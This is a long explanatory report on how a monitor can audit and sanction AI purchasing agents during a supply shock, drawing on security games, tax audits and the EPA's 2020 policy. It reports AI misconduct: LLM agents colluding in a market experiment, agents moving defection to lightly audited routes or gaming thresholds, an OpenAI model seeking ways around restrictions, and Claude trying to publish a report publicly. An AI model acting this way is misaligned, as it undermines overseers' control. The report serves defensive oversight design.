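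Even if the weights don't deter anyone, they determine how many defectors the auditors reach. For the port closure, the low estimate was one defector among the oil buyers and the high estimate was 50, with 19 elsewhere in both. The table also includes a case where all 50 move their hoarding into the lightly audited group.

| Defectors reached within 30 days | Uniform draw | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
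| Low estimate (20 defectors) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| High estimate (69 defectors) | 4 | 30 |
| High estimate, after all 50 move | 4 | 1 |

Weighting loses little if the monitor is wrong about the oil buyers and gains a lot if it is right. The risk is displacement, in which defectors switch to agents that are less likely to be audited. An owner with several stores could order the oil through one that normally sells none, or hoard margarine instead. The weighted draw still reaches more defectors than the uniform one unless about nine in ten of them switch, and switching may be awkward or less profitable. But the monitor should consider substitute goods and sister stores before deciding which agents to audit heavily.

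*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) also found that ties between agents matter. It simulated agents, built as neural networks, that had learned to keep quiet about unsafe tasks, and compared ways to divide the same audit budget on 24 networks of these agents. Giving every agent the same odds of an audit never met the study's standard for an adequate plan, while one set of odds that took account of the ties between agents met it on all 24 networks. Agents completed 99.98% of unsafe tasks under an allocation that ignored their groups, compared with about 58% under the tie-aware odds. The simulation has no environmental shock, and its agents are much simpler than a purchasing agent.

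### Odds that leave a defector indifferent

Security games offer a systematic way to limit displacement. They model a defender with too few guards to cover every target and an attacker who watches the defender before choosing where to attack. The defender sets the odds of guarding each target so that the attacker's best targets are all equally attractive.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, give the formula. In the terms used here, if an agent can gain *g* at a target, loses *L* if auditors catch it, and can expect *x* from its best alternative, the odds of an audit at that target should be

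(*g* − *x*) / *L*.

Their fastest method starts with the most attractive target and adds coverage until the attacker finds the second equally attractive. It then adds coverage to both until the third is equally attractive, and continues until the guards run out or one target has full coverage. It tracks only the probability that each target is covered, so it doesn't have to consider every assignment of guards, of which there are about 17 trillion with even ten guards and 100 targets.

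In a hypothetical example using the supermarkets, the monitor has 600 audits for the month and visits no store twice. The table shows an agent's expected gain from defecting in each group, given that it loses £1,000 if auditors catch it.

| Stores | Gain before audits | Uniform odds (6%) | Equalising odds (37%, 17%, 2%) | Odds that fully deter the first two groups (41%, 21%, 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
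| 500 that buy oil | £400 | £340 | £30 | −£10 |
| 1,500 that buy other fats | £200 | £140 | £30 | −£10 |
| 8,000 others | £50 | −£10 | £30 | £40 |

If an owner can shift its hoarding to any store, the equalising odds are best, because they cut the most it can gain from £340 to £30. If each agent is tied to its own store, the same odds deter nobody, since every agent still gains £30 by defecting. In that case the odds in the last column work much better, because they deter all 2,000 stores with a serious temptation and leave the rest a gain of £40. A monitor therefore needs some idea of how easily defection can move between stores before it adopts a method from airport security.

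The method can also set the odds for some agents to zero. With 200 audits, the equalising odds are 25%, 5% and 0%. An attacker who can choose freely won't pick a £50 target when others offer £150, but 8,000 agents that can't choose could each gain £50 with no risk of an audit. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, which studies people who misreport to get benefits or credit, uses odds of the same form and also leaves the least profitable claims unaudited. Both results assume the gains are known. An audit floor protects the monitor if its estimates of the gains are wrong, which is quite likely early in a shock.

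### Randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport can't staff every road checkpoint at once, so they have used odds of this kind to choose which to staff. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program that began scheduling their checkpoints in August 2007 and their dog patrols that November. For each road, the program considers how likely a checkpoint is to catch an attacker and how much damage an attack from there would do, with separate figures for different types of attacker. It then calculates the best odds for each combination of checkpoints and uses them to pick the schedule at random.

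If officers have two checkpoints for three roads, and one road has little value to an attacker, the program might choose the two valuable roads 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. The minor road then still has a checkpoint 30% of the time. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, but the program warns them when an override departs far from its probabilities, because frequent overrides would undo the optimisation. A supermarket chain could use a similar warning when managers repeatedly excuse one store from audits.

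Most of the evidence that the program works comes from its own model. In that model, three dog teams with weighted odds did better than six with equal odds. But the researchers used the same assumed payoffs to design the schedule and to score it, so that result was almost inevitable. Laboratory tests are somewhat more convincing. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that weighted odds also beat equal odds against people who played a game of pirates and treasure for money.

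Evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Seven stops in January 2009 found firearms, but nobody knows how many a different schedule would have found. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that the arrests don't come from a controlled experiment. The airport also changed several things at once. Police had previously staffed one checkpoint all day in a fixed sequence, and a larger budget then let them run several and move them during the day.

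Nobody measured deterrence, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible to measure directly because it means counting attacks that didn't happen. A supermarket chain could more easily estimate it by giving randomly chosen groups of oil buyers different audit odds, telling their owners the odds, and later comparing how much stock went missing in each group.

### Why the monitor also needs a random sample

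A monitor often learns its weights from past audits, but a shock changes which agents are worth auditing. Suppose last year's audits found most of the hoarding in stores that sell spirits and baby formula. When the port closes, auditors who follow a model trained on those audits return to the same stores and find little. They don't audit the oil buyers, so the model never gets the results that could correct it. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with judging a new AI agent from old operational logs, which have blind spots where the agent behaves differently from the system that produced them.

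Theory doesn't offer a quick way to relearn the weights. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* includes a learning method for populations that change every round, but the guaranteed limit on its average loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A 30-day shock with a daily draw has only 30 rounds.

Random audits also let the monitor estimate how many agents are defecting, as long as it records each agent's chance of being audited. The monitor counts each defector it finds as 1 divided by that chance. Suppose that in the first week, 105 audits of oil buyers find ten hoarders and 35 audits elsewhere find none. Each audited oil buyer represents about 4.8 agents, so the ten hoarders represent about 48, or 0.5% of all agents. Dividing 10 by 140 would give 7%, which is far too high because the monitor mostly audited agents it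 considered risky.

The estimate for the other stores is much less certain. If 8% of them were hoarding, 35 audits would still have about a 5% chance of finding none, and finding just one hoarder would have raised the estimate by 271. After 30 days, 150 clean audits would make a rate above 2% unlikely, but 2% is still ten times the calm rate. Five audits a day are enough to detect a very large rise in hoarding among the lightly audited stores, but too few to detect a moderate one.

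*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether an organisation still understands the research its AI systems produce, recommends a similar mixture. Some audits would be random or spread across organisational units so that trends are meaningful, while others would follow risk cues to find problems early when failures are rare.

### Combining both aims in tax audits

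Tax authorities have faced this choice for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs two programmes, one that audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate total underpayment and another that targets returns on which tax is likely to be underpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a single random selection process could serve both purposes.

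Their method, adaptive bin sampling, predicts how much each audit would recover and groups returns with similar predictions. It picks a group at random, giving higher odds to groups with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group. One setting controls how much the odds rise with the predicted amount, and another sets an audit floor by guaranteeing every group a minimum chance of being picked. Because the odds of selecting each return are known, the method can weight the results to represent the whole population, as in the oil example.

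Henderson and colleagues tested it on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the IRS already knew how much tax each filer owed. Each selection method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The researchers repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

| How the method chose returns | Money found | Bias of the estimated average underpayment | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
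|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, plus a 10% random sample | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, best setting for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, steadier setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

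The lottery nearly eliminated the bias and lost little revenue, since the revenue differences among the first four rows are within the margin of error. This is encouraging for a monitor that worries an audit floor would waste audits.

The last two columns of error need to be read together, however, because an estimate with no bias can still be far off in any one run. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 10% for the second method, compared with 31% and 25% for the two versions of adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are provably unbiased. A monitor in a month-long shock might care more about accuracy in a single run. But the second method's smaller error depends on a prediction model trained on earlier years, and a sudden shock could make that model wrong in ways nobody can check without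 random audits.

Auditing more where scores are noisy may not catch more defectors. One method in the test gave extra priority to tax returns whose predictions were uncertain. It audited more high earners, whose returns were harder to predict, but found no more money. Noise is still a reason to audit more often if the monitor wants information.

The test used returns that people had already filed, so it couldn't measure deterrence. Tax rules and incomes also change gradually from year to year, so old data is more useful for tax audits than it would be on the first day of a port closure.

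### Sampling the logs of AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents also use samples when there are too many logs to read. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of the software that surrounds AI models in everyday workflows, drew 80 runs for each combination of model and software, 20 with full marks and 60 without. It deliberately took more failures, but it recorded each run's chance of selection, so its results can still describe the whole set. A language model then labelled the errors. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) had people read 40 randomly sampled runs from each of three coding agents, a total of 2,822 steps. Its sample kept successes and failures in roughly their natural proportions.

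A good sample doesn't help much if the reviewers approve everything. In *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), two reviewers judged 87 of 1,125 agent runs, selected to cover different models, conditions and outcomes. On one question they agreed on 86 of the 87 runs, but one reviewer had marked every run valid, so the agreement was no better than chance. A monitor should check whether its auditors ever disagree before it treats clean audits as reassuring.

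These studies sampled logs to understand or score agents, not to catch agents that were hiding something. A monitor could still adopt their practice of recording each log's chance of being selected.

### The burden on honest stores

Weighted audits fall most heavily on stores that the shock has already hit. If 10% of the oil buyers are hoarding, the other 450 are honest, and they get 13 or 14 of the 15 audits a day. Over the month, about 113 of the 500 oil buyers will get at least two audits by chance, and about 30 will get at least three. Each audit takes staff away from a store that is short of oil. Henderson and colleagues note that in tax enforcement, audits that find nothing can seem unfair to taxpayers and may make them less compliant later.

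Weighting doesn't increase the total burden on honest agents. A uniform draw would audit almost 20 honest stores a day, and the weighted draw audits between 18 and 19. But weighting concentrates the audits on a few stores, and an honest manager could fairly object to being audited more often just for selling cooking oil near a closed port.

The chain could limit each store to two full audits a month. With a cap alone, a store that reached it early would face no more audits that month. It would be better to switch that store to a lighter check and keep its odds of being checked the same. Nobody seems to have tested such a cap on AI agents.

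The monitor can also start with a lighter check for every agent and save full audits for doubtful cases. Suppose comparing a store's deliveries and till sales with its reported stock takes a quarter of the time of a full audit, finds 70% of hoards and wrongly flags 10% of honest stores. The monitor could replace nine of its 15 daily full audits of oil buyers with 36 of these checks and use the other six on the stores they flag. The chance of catching a hoarder within 30 days would rise from 60% to about 79%, while full audits of honest oil buyers would fall from 13 or 14 a day to about three.

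*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for supervising personal AI agents, proposes choosing checks in much this way. It prioritises checks that detect the most per unit of cost and randomises which of the agent's claims they cover. Its formula treats checks as independent, so two that each find 70% of faults would together find 91%. But if both rely on the same false stock report, the second adds nothing. The quick check should therefore rely on delivery and till records, and auditors should fully audit a few of the stores that pass it.

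## Deciding what happens to a flagged agent

How a monitor treats an agent flagged by an alert or an audit affects how many agents it can flag. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a software company that uses its screen for Claude Code, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a blocked action. Gusto can tolerate this rate because the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. If every block shut the agent down, few companies would keep using the screen.

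In the constructed example, the best threshold during the shock was 5.2 when a miss was as bad as 20 false alarms. If a flag instead starts an automatic check that does a tenth as much harm to an honest agent as before, a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, and the best threshold falls to 2.9. Each day, the monitor then flags about 14 of the 20 defectors instead of five, and about 720 honest agents instead of 47.

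This works only if software handles most of those flags, because reviewers can still examine only 50 agents a day. The check also has to lead to action that prevents harm. If the milder response prevents only a tenth as much of the defectors' harm, the two changes cancel out and the best threshold is 5.2 again.

### Five steps from a question to a suspension

For the purchasing agents, the monitor could use five responses, listed here from the least to the most harmful for an honest store.

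| Response | What the monitor does | Effect on an honest store | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an explanation | Asks why the order is so large and checks the answer against delivery records and port notices | Almost none | Nothing directly |
| Read the full record | Examines the agent's orders, stock reports and messages since the shock began | None, but it takes up review capacity | Nothing directly |
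| Narrow permissions | Caps orders at expected sales, or requires approval for new suppliers | Slower adaptation | Most further hoarding |
| Hold irreversible actions | Delays long contracts and sales of stock outside the chain until a person approves them | May lose a good deal | Harm that the chain can't undo |
| Suspend the agent | Hands ordering to a person or a standing order | Loses its agent when it most needs one | Everything the agent might do |

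Later steps require stronger evidence, but the monitor doesn't always have to start with the first one. If a flagged agent is about to sell the region's reserve stock to an outside wholesaler, the monitor should hold the sale before asking questions.

When the monitor checks an explanation, it should check the amount as well as the reason. An agent that orders 90 extra cases of oil a day can truthfully cite the port closure, but delivery records may show that the closure accounts for only 50. The agent may have a good reason for the other 40 too, so the next step is to read its record.

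Software should probably do the first reading. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic screen blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers approved most of those commands. People may do better when they judge a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject about 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of Claude's plans. They presumably reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, a reviewer who reads one account of an agent's whole week will probably notice more than one who approves its orders one at a time.

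An internal incident at Anthropic shows how a hold can work when an agent is adapting to a small outage. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The screen blocked the action and prompted the user to decide what to do next, so the company avoided a leak without ending the session. Under a stricter rule, the screen should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of those actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

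Suspending an agent requires a ready substitute. If a store's agent stops ordering during a shortage, the store will run out of many goods besides oil, so the chain should keep a simple standing order for each store that a manager can adjust by hand.

### Low thresholds for questions, high thresholds for penalties

The case for flagging more agents applies to the first two steps, which gather evidence, but it is much weaker for penalties. The economist Pearce explained the reason in a 1992 passage about cartels, which yyasuda (2010) quotes in a blog post. If a cartel punishes more mildly but in response to a wider set of signals, it generally loses efficiency, because the wider set is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

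In the constructed example, the monitor could penalise every agent that scores above 6 during the shock, or every agent that scores above 3. The lower threshold catches 69% of defectors instead of 16%, so a penalty about a quarter as large deters them equally well. But it also catches 6.7% of honest agents instead of 0.1%, so even with the smaller penalty, honest agents as a group would bear about 12 times as much in penalties. The monitor should therefore ask many agents for explanations and penalise only those it finds better evidence against.

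*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a ladder of this kind in an experiment where pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two goods. Without intervention, the agents often colluded by each taking over the market for one good. The researchers compared this baseline with a written ban in the agents' prompts and with a system of enforced sanctions. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

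The enforcement system first issued a public warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort removed it from the market for a few rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time, and firms whose markets became competitive again could earn credits that reduced their fines. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs with no rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with enforcement.

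The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough. The researchers set the detector to avoid false alarms and accepted that it would miss some early collusion. In runs that had sanctions, the first one took effect around the fifth round.

The comparison tested the whole package, so it doesn't show that gradual steps work better than an immediate heavy fine. No run included an environmental shock, which would be a serious problem for this detector. One of its signals is several firms changing their output in the same direction at once, and every honest store that sells oil would do that when the port closed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to game the fixed thresholds.

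### Punishing when nobody may have cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) makes the classic argument against withholding penalties until the monitor knows who cheated. In its model, the firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep prices high, but each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. If the price falls, demand may have dropped, or another firm may have secretly sold more than its share.

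The firms agree on a *trigger price* and a length of punishment. While the market price stays above the trigger, each firm keeps to its restricted output. When the price falls below the trigger, for a fixed number of periods they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, and then they restrict output again. A firm that cheats makes this price war more likely, so it risks several periods of high profits for one period of extra sales.

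If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the price wars well, cheating is unprofitable and no firm does it. Every price war then starts because demand fell, and the firms know this. They still have to go through with it, though none of them deserves the punishment. If they excused low prices, each firm could cheat and blame demand, and the agreement would collapse.

The same reasoning applies to stores that share oil if they learn only whether the shared stock has fallen below an agreed level. In a made-up example, sharing is worth *s* = £400 a week to each store, and a store can gain *g* = £400 by hoarding in one week. The stock falls below the agreed level by chance in *h* = 10% of weeks if every store is honest, and in *c* = 50% if one hoards. When it does, the stores stop sharing for *T* weeks. Money next week counts for *w* = 95% of money now. The suspension then costs each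 store

*D* = *s* × (1 − *w*ᵀ) / (1 − *w* + *w* × *h* × (1 − *w*ᵀ)),

and hoarding doesn't pay if

*w* × (*c* − *h*) × *D* > *g*.

With a three-week suspension, the left side is £341, so hoarding is still profitable. With a four-week suspension it is £417, which is just enough to deter hoarding. Honest stores then share for an average of ten weeks before a chance event triggers a four-week suspension, so they lose the benefits of sharing 29% of the time even though nobody hoards.

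During a shock, the signal may become too noisy for any suspension to deter hoarding. If the stock falls short in 30% of weeks when every store is honest and in 60% when one hoards, even ending the arrangement forever puts only £340 at risk. The stores would need a better trigger, a smaller gain from hoarding or a way to find out who hoarded.

*Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) analyses a cartel that chooses the best trigger price and length of punishment. The cartel generally produces more than the amount that would maximise joint profit in a single period. As demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows, the best output stays the same or rises further, and with very many firms it approaches the level they would produce without any agreement. An agreement should therefore be less demanding in noisier conditions, for example by sharing only part of the stock,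 so that there is less to gain by cheating.

### Evidence for leniency

Experiments with people give more support to patience. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. In most sessions, the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each player's choice. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner intended, so a defection might have been an accident.

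The researchers varied the benefit from 1.5 to four times the cost. They also ran sessions at the highest benefit, some with an error rate of 1/16 and others with no errors. In the table for that benefit level, leniency means continuing to cooperate after the partner's first defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating.

| Error rate | Rounds with cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
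|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more lenient and forgiving when defections could be accidents, and many gave that as their reason. Both tendencies were somewhat weaker at the higher error rate than at the lower one. Fudenberg and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

Leniency was also advantageous if cooperation was valuable enough. The researchers estimated which strategies the players had used and simulated how well each would do against that mix. The table shows the expected payoffs in points at an error rate of 1/8.

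| Strategy | Benefit 1.5 times the cost | 2.5 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.7 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Never cooperate again after one defection | 3.0 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Copy the partner's last move | 2.4 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Retaliate once after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 14.7 | 29.7 |

When the benefit of cooperating was only 1.5 times the cost, always defecting did best, and no cooperative strategy could have been stable. At higher ratios, lenient strategies were among the best that people used, and permanent retaliation after a single defection did badly. FORRT's replication atlas entry for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

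Lenient strategies can be exploited, however. If someone retaliates only after two defections in a row, a player can defect every second round without triggering retaliation, except when errors occur. A player who defected first and then behaved leniently would have earned slightly more than any strategy that people used. Nobody seems to have noticed this, perhaps because the sessions were short. A monitor can't assume that AI agents, or owners who keep records, will overlook it for long.

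### When to punish and when to wait

The price-war model and the experiment lead to different conclusions mainly because the players can see different things. In the experiment, each player could see who had defected but not whether it was deliberate. The cartel's firms couldn't tell whether anyone had cheated, let alone who. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette that was closer to the cartel's situation, because players saw only a noisy signal that couldn't show which of them had defected. Those players mostly reacted to the latest signal alone, without waiting for a second one.

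A monitor can usually identify individual agents, and if it can't, it can often pay to find out. In the earlier example where 3,000 cases of oil were missing from the stores' reports, the equivalent of a price war would be ending the sharing arrangement for everyone. Counting the stock in a random sample of storerooms would be far better. During the count, the chain could slightly lower the order cap for all stores in the region, under a rule announced beforehand. This would keep "it was probably the port" from becoming an accepted excuse and do little harm to honest stores.

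If the monitor can identify the agent, noise is a strong reason for leniency. By a rough calculation, about a third of the defections players saw in the first round at the 1/8 error rate were accidents. In the constructed example, 98% of the agents that score above 3 on a day during the shock are honest.

Waiting for a second flag before penalising an agent can make penalties much more accurate. If the monitor penalises only agents that score above 3 on two days in a row, and honest scores vary independently from day to day, it wrongly penalises about 45 honest agents and catches nine or ten defectors. A single-day threshold of 5.2 wrongly penalises about as many honest agents but catches only five defectors. As with averaging several days' scores, the advantage shrinks if honest agents stay unusual for days. The monitor should also count two flags within a week, since an agent that hoards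 every other day would rarely be flagged two days in a row.

The gain from defecting limits this patience. If the first offence brings only a warning, each store can keep one £400 hoard without penalty. The monitor can largely avoid this by separating recovery from punishment. Whenever a stock count confirms a hoard, the chain should take the oil back, even if it forgives the store. If the chain can't recover the gain, for instance because the store has sold the oil at shortage prices, it has to penalise the store at the first confirmed offence.

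### What penalties do to honest agents

A penalty can change an agent's behaviour during the current deployment or through later training, and the evidence on both is thin.

Within a deployment, the effect depends on what the agent remembers. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks won't become more cautious because the monitor held its order yesterday, though a lower order limit still constrains it. The agents in the collusion experiment kept notes on their plans and read a status notice every round, so a fine could affect their next decision.

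If a monitor wrongly penalised an honest purchasing agent that kept such notes, the agent might go back to its usual order size and supplier, which would leave the store short. Similarly, the agents that stopped learning in Helm and colleagues' simulation got most of the changed answers wrong. An agent could also look for a route that the monitor doesn't check, or its owner could tell it to stay under the limit. Nobody seems to have measured how often wrongly penalised agents do either.

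Later training could spread a mistake much further, because a new version of the model may run in every store. If developers labelled every flag raised during the shock at a threshold of 3 as bad behaviour, 98% of those labels would be wrong. The model might learn to avoid adapting, or to adapt in ways that keep its score low. The second would make it harder to monitor. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been tested with flags raised during a shock.

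Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using sanctions and recoveries as feedback to train agents, a method they call Reinforcement Learning through Institutional Feedback. They haven't tested it. Anyone who tries it should use only confirmed cases and include agents that reviewers cleared as examples of acceptable adaptation. A mistaken penalty that expires after a week does limited damage, but a wrong lesson learned in training may be hard to find and undo.

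### OpenAI's pause and partial restoration

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a real case in which the company went straight to suspension. OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for ways around it. Its actions sometimes looked acceptable one by one, although a user wouldn't have approved the result. The company's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour.

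OpenAI paused all internal access to the model, built new evaluations from the incidents, and looked for causes it could correct. It found, for example, that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. This differs from training on every flag a monitor raises, because OpenAI had diagnosed the cause it trained against.

They also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the record and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore interrupts the work and takes some time to review. The weak point is the user, who wants the work finished and may approve too easily, as Anthropic's testers did.

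Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. In its July account, several weeks after access resumed, it reported no serious circumvention since then.

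This is a company's description of its own work, and it gives no figures for false alarms or misses. Only a few situations were recreated, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions the second time. The trouble also came from a new model, whereas an environmental shock changes the conditions around an existing one.

It made sense for OpenAI to suspend every copy of its experimental model because they all shared the same tendency, and stopping one session would have left the others running. A supermarket chain would face the same choice if it found that the model in all its purchasing agents tended to hoard when supplies ran short. But OpenAI was pausing only limited internal use, whereas a chain that suspended all its purchasing agents during a shortage would leave thousands of stores to order by hand. Unless the harm was severe, the chain would do better to cap every agent's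 orders and hold the irreversible ones while it looked for the cause.

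## Ending the emergency settings and checking what they missed

When the port reopens, the emergency settings stay in force until someone changes them. Suppose the monitor in the constructed example raised its alert threshold to 5.2 during the shock, and the spread of honest scores has since fallen back to 1. At 5.2, it now flags about two of the 20 defectors a day, compared with nearly 18 at the best calm threshold of 2.8, and raises almost no false alarms. The operator sees two alerts a day, both correct, and could easily conclude that the monitor is working well.

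Few people have a reason to object if the relaxed threshold stays in place after a shock. Reviewers have a short queue, store managers get their orders, and the threshold may benefit some agents. Restoring the old threshold brings back about 25 false alarms a day, and whoever proposes it will probably be blamed for them. Strict settings can also outlast a shock. A cap on oil orders that made sense during the closure will stop honest stores from restocking if it remains afterward.

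### Setting an end date and an exit test

The operator should write an end date and an exit test into the emergency plan before any shock. On the end date, perhaps 14 days after the port closes, the settings lapse unless a named person renews them and records why. That person shouldn't be the head of the review team, because the team's workload rises when a relaxed threshold ends.

The exit test sets the conditions for ending the emergency settings early. Like the confirmation that a shock has begun, it should rely on facts the agents can't influence. This is because a hoarding agent benefits from every extra day of the emergency, and its hoarding can prolong the shortage.

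It would be better to end the emergency settings once the suppliers' own records show deliveries at 90% of their old level for seven days in a row than to wait for a day on which none of the 500 oil buyers reports a shortage. If each honest store has a 1% chance of running short on an ordinary day, fewer than one day in a hundred will be free of shortage reports, and even then a single false report can keep the settings in place.

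Honest behaviour may also settle while the port is still closed. Once most stores have a regular new supplier, looking for one no longer explains a strange order, so the monitor can start to tighten scrutiny. In the constructed example, the best threshold falls from 5.2 to 3.8 when the spread drops from 2 to 1.5.

### The US environmental agency's temporary policy

American supervisors relaxed checks in two large programmes in 2020. Both cases are useful here, although they concern people and firms rather than AI agents.

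The EPA relies heavily on companies to measure and report their own pollution. In a memo of 26 March 2020, its head of enforcement announced that the agency did not expect to fine companies for missing routine monitoring, sampling, laboratory tests or reports (Bodine 2020, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA’s Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*). This applied only if the agency agreed that Covid-19 was the cause and the company supplied proof if asked.

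The policy was narrower than a general amnesty. It did not cover criminal violations, and the agency asked companies to report equipment failures that might push pollution over a legal limit and expected drinking-water suppliers to keep sampling as usual. The agency also had a reasonable argument for the policy. According to ENR's *Watchdog Says EPA Fell Short on Key 10-Year Enforcement Measures*, the agency objected to making plants either close or put their workers at risk for routine monitoring.

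But the policy had no end date. In the memo, the agency promised only to reassess the need for it regularly and to give at least seven days' notice before ending it. Nine states sued in May, calling the policy unlawful (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The agency announced in June that it would phase the policy out, and ended it on 31 August, while the pandemic continued. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* quotes the agency's explanation that companies had had five months to adjust. Whether companies have had time to adjust is a sensible test for ending such a policy, and the agency could have announced it in March. On the day the policy ended, the White House told federal agencies to consider lighter enforcement for companies that tried in good faith to comply, so some leniency may have continued.

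The policy also waived the measurements that would have shown its effects. Grist reports that companies ran 40% fewer smokestack tests in March and April than a year earlier. Over the same two months, 325 facilities told the agency that they could not submit their water-quality reports, and more than 16,500 others simply didn't submit them. Heavy non-reporting had happened before, and some of it was allowed this time because companies could keep their explanations on file if reporting wasn't practicable. But the agency also said in the memo that it would not generally ask companies to catch up on missed monitoring that was due more often than every three months, and nobody can now reconstruct those readings.

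### What happened to pollution

Researchers therefore had to estimate the effect from public air monitors. Persico and Johnson (2021), *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that after the policy began, pollution rose 11.8% in counties with more sites on the federal register of toxic releases, compared with counties that had fewer. An early version, Persico and Johnson (2020), *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, describes the method, which compares counties with at least six such sites to counties with one to five, before and after 26 March, and assumes that pollution in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The early version used air readings up to 25 April, so it covers only the first month of the policy.

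The link to Covid-19 is less certain. In the July 2020 version, affected counties had 39% more cases and 19% more deaths, Kowalski reports in *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. The published figures are 53% and 10.6%. The pollution estimate stayed between about 12% and 14% throughout.

Even the pollution estimate doesn't fully separate opportunism from real difficulty, a problem monitors face in any shock. Reviewers at the first journal pointed out that sick workers and other disruptions could have raised pollution without any company taking advantage of the policy. Persico and Johnson then left out counties that had reported Covid-19 cases before the policy began, and the results barely changed. This check helps, but lockdowns also disrupted plants in counties without recorded cases. Counties where pollution rose had more facilities that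 the agency had already listed as high-priority violators, which is somewhat stronger evidence of opportunism.

An EPA spokesperson told Grist that the research gave "no support" for blaming the policy. She said the agency had not curtailed enforcement and had opened more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases between mid-March and the end of July. But Bloomberg Government's *Relaxed EPA Enforcement Threatens Mission, Agency Watchdog Says* (2020) reports that the EPA's own inspector general warned in June that a further reduction in enforcement put the agency's mission at greater risk.

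The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly During Coronavirus* (2021) counted the checks made by state and local agencies, which account for about 98.5% of all air-pollution checks. It found only a small national fall in the 2020 fiscal year, but at the largest polluters the change ranged from an 88% drop in one state or territory to a 234% rise in another. More than five months of that fiscal year came before the pandemic, so the annual total understates the fall in spring. State agencies had also moved some inspections off-site, and the EPA had not yet assessed the effect. A chain that relaxes its monitor should likewise count audits by region, because the national total can stay steady even if audits stop in one region.

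### Pandemic loans that went out before the checks

The Paycheck Protection Program lent American businesses $793 billion during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans, private lenders issued them, and borrowers who spent the money on wages and other approved costs didn't have to repay it. The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran the programme and also made disaster loans directly.

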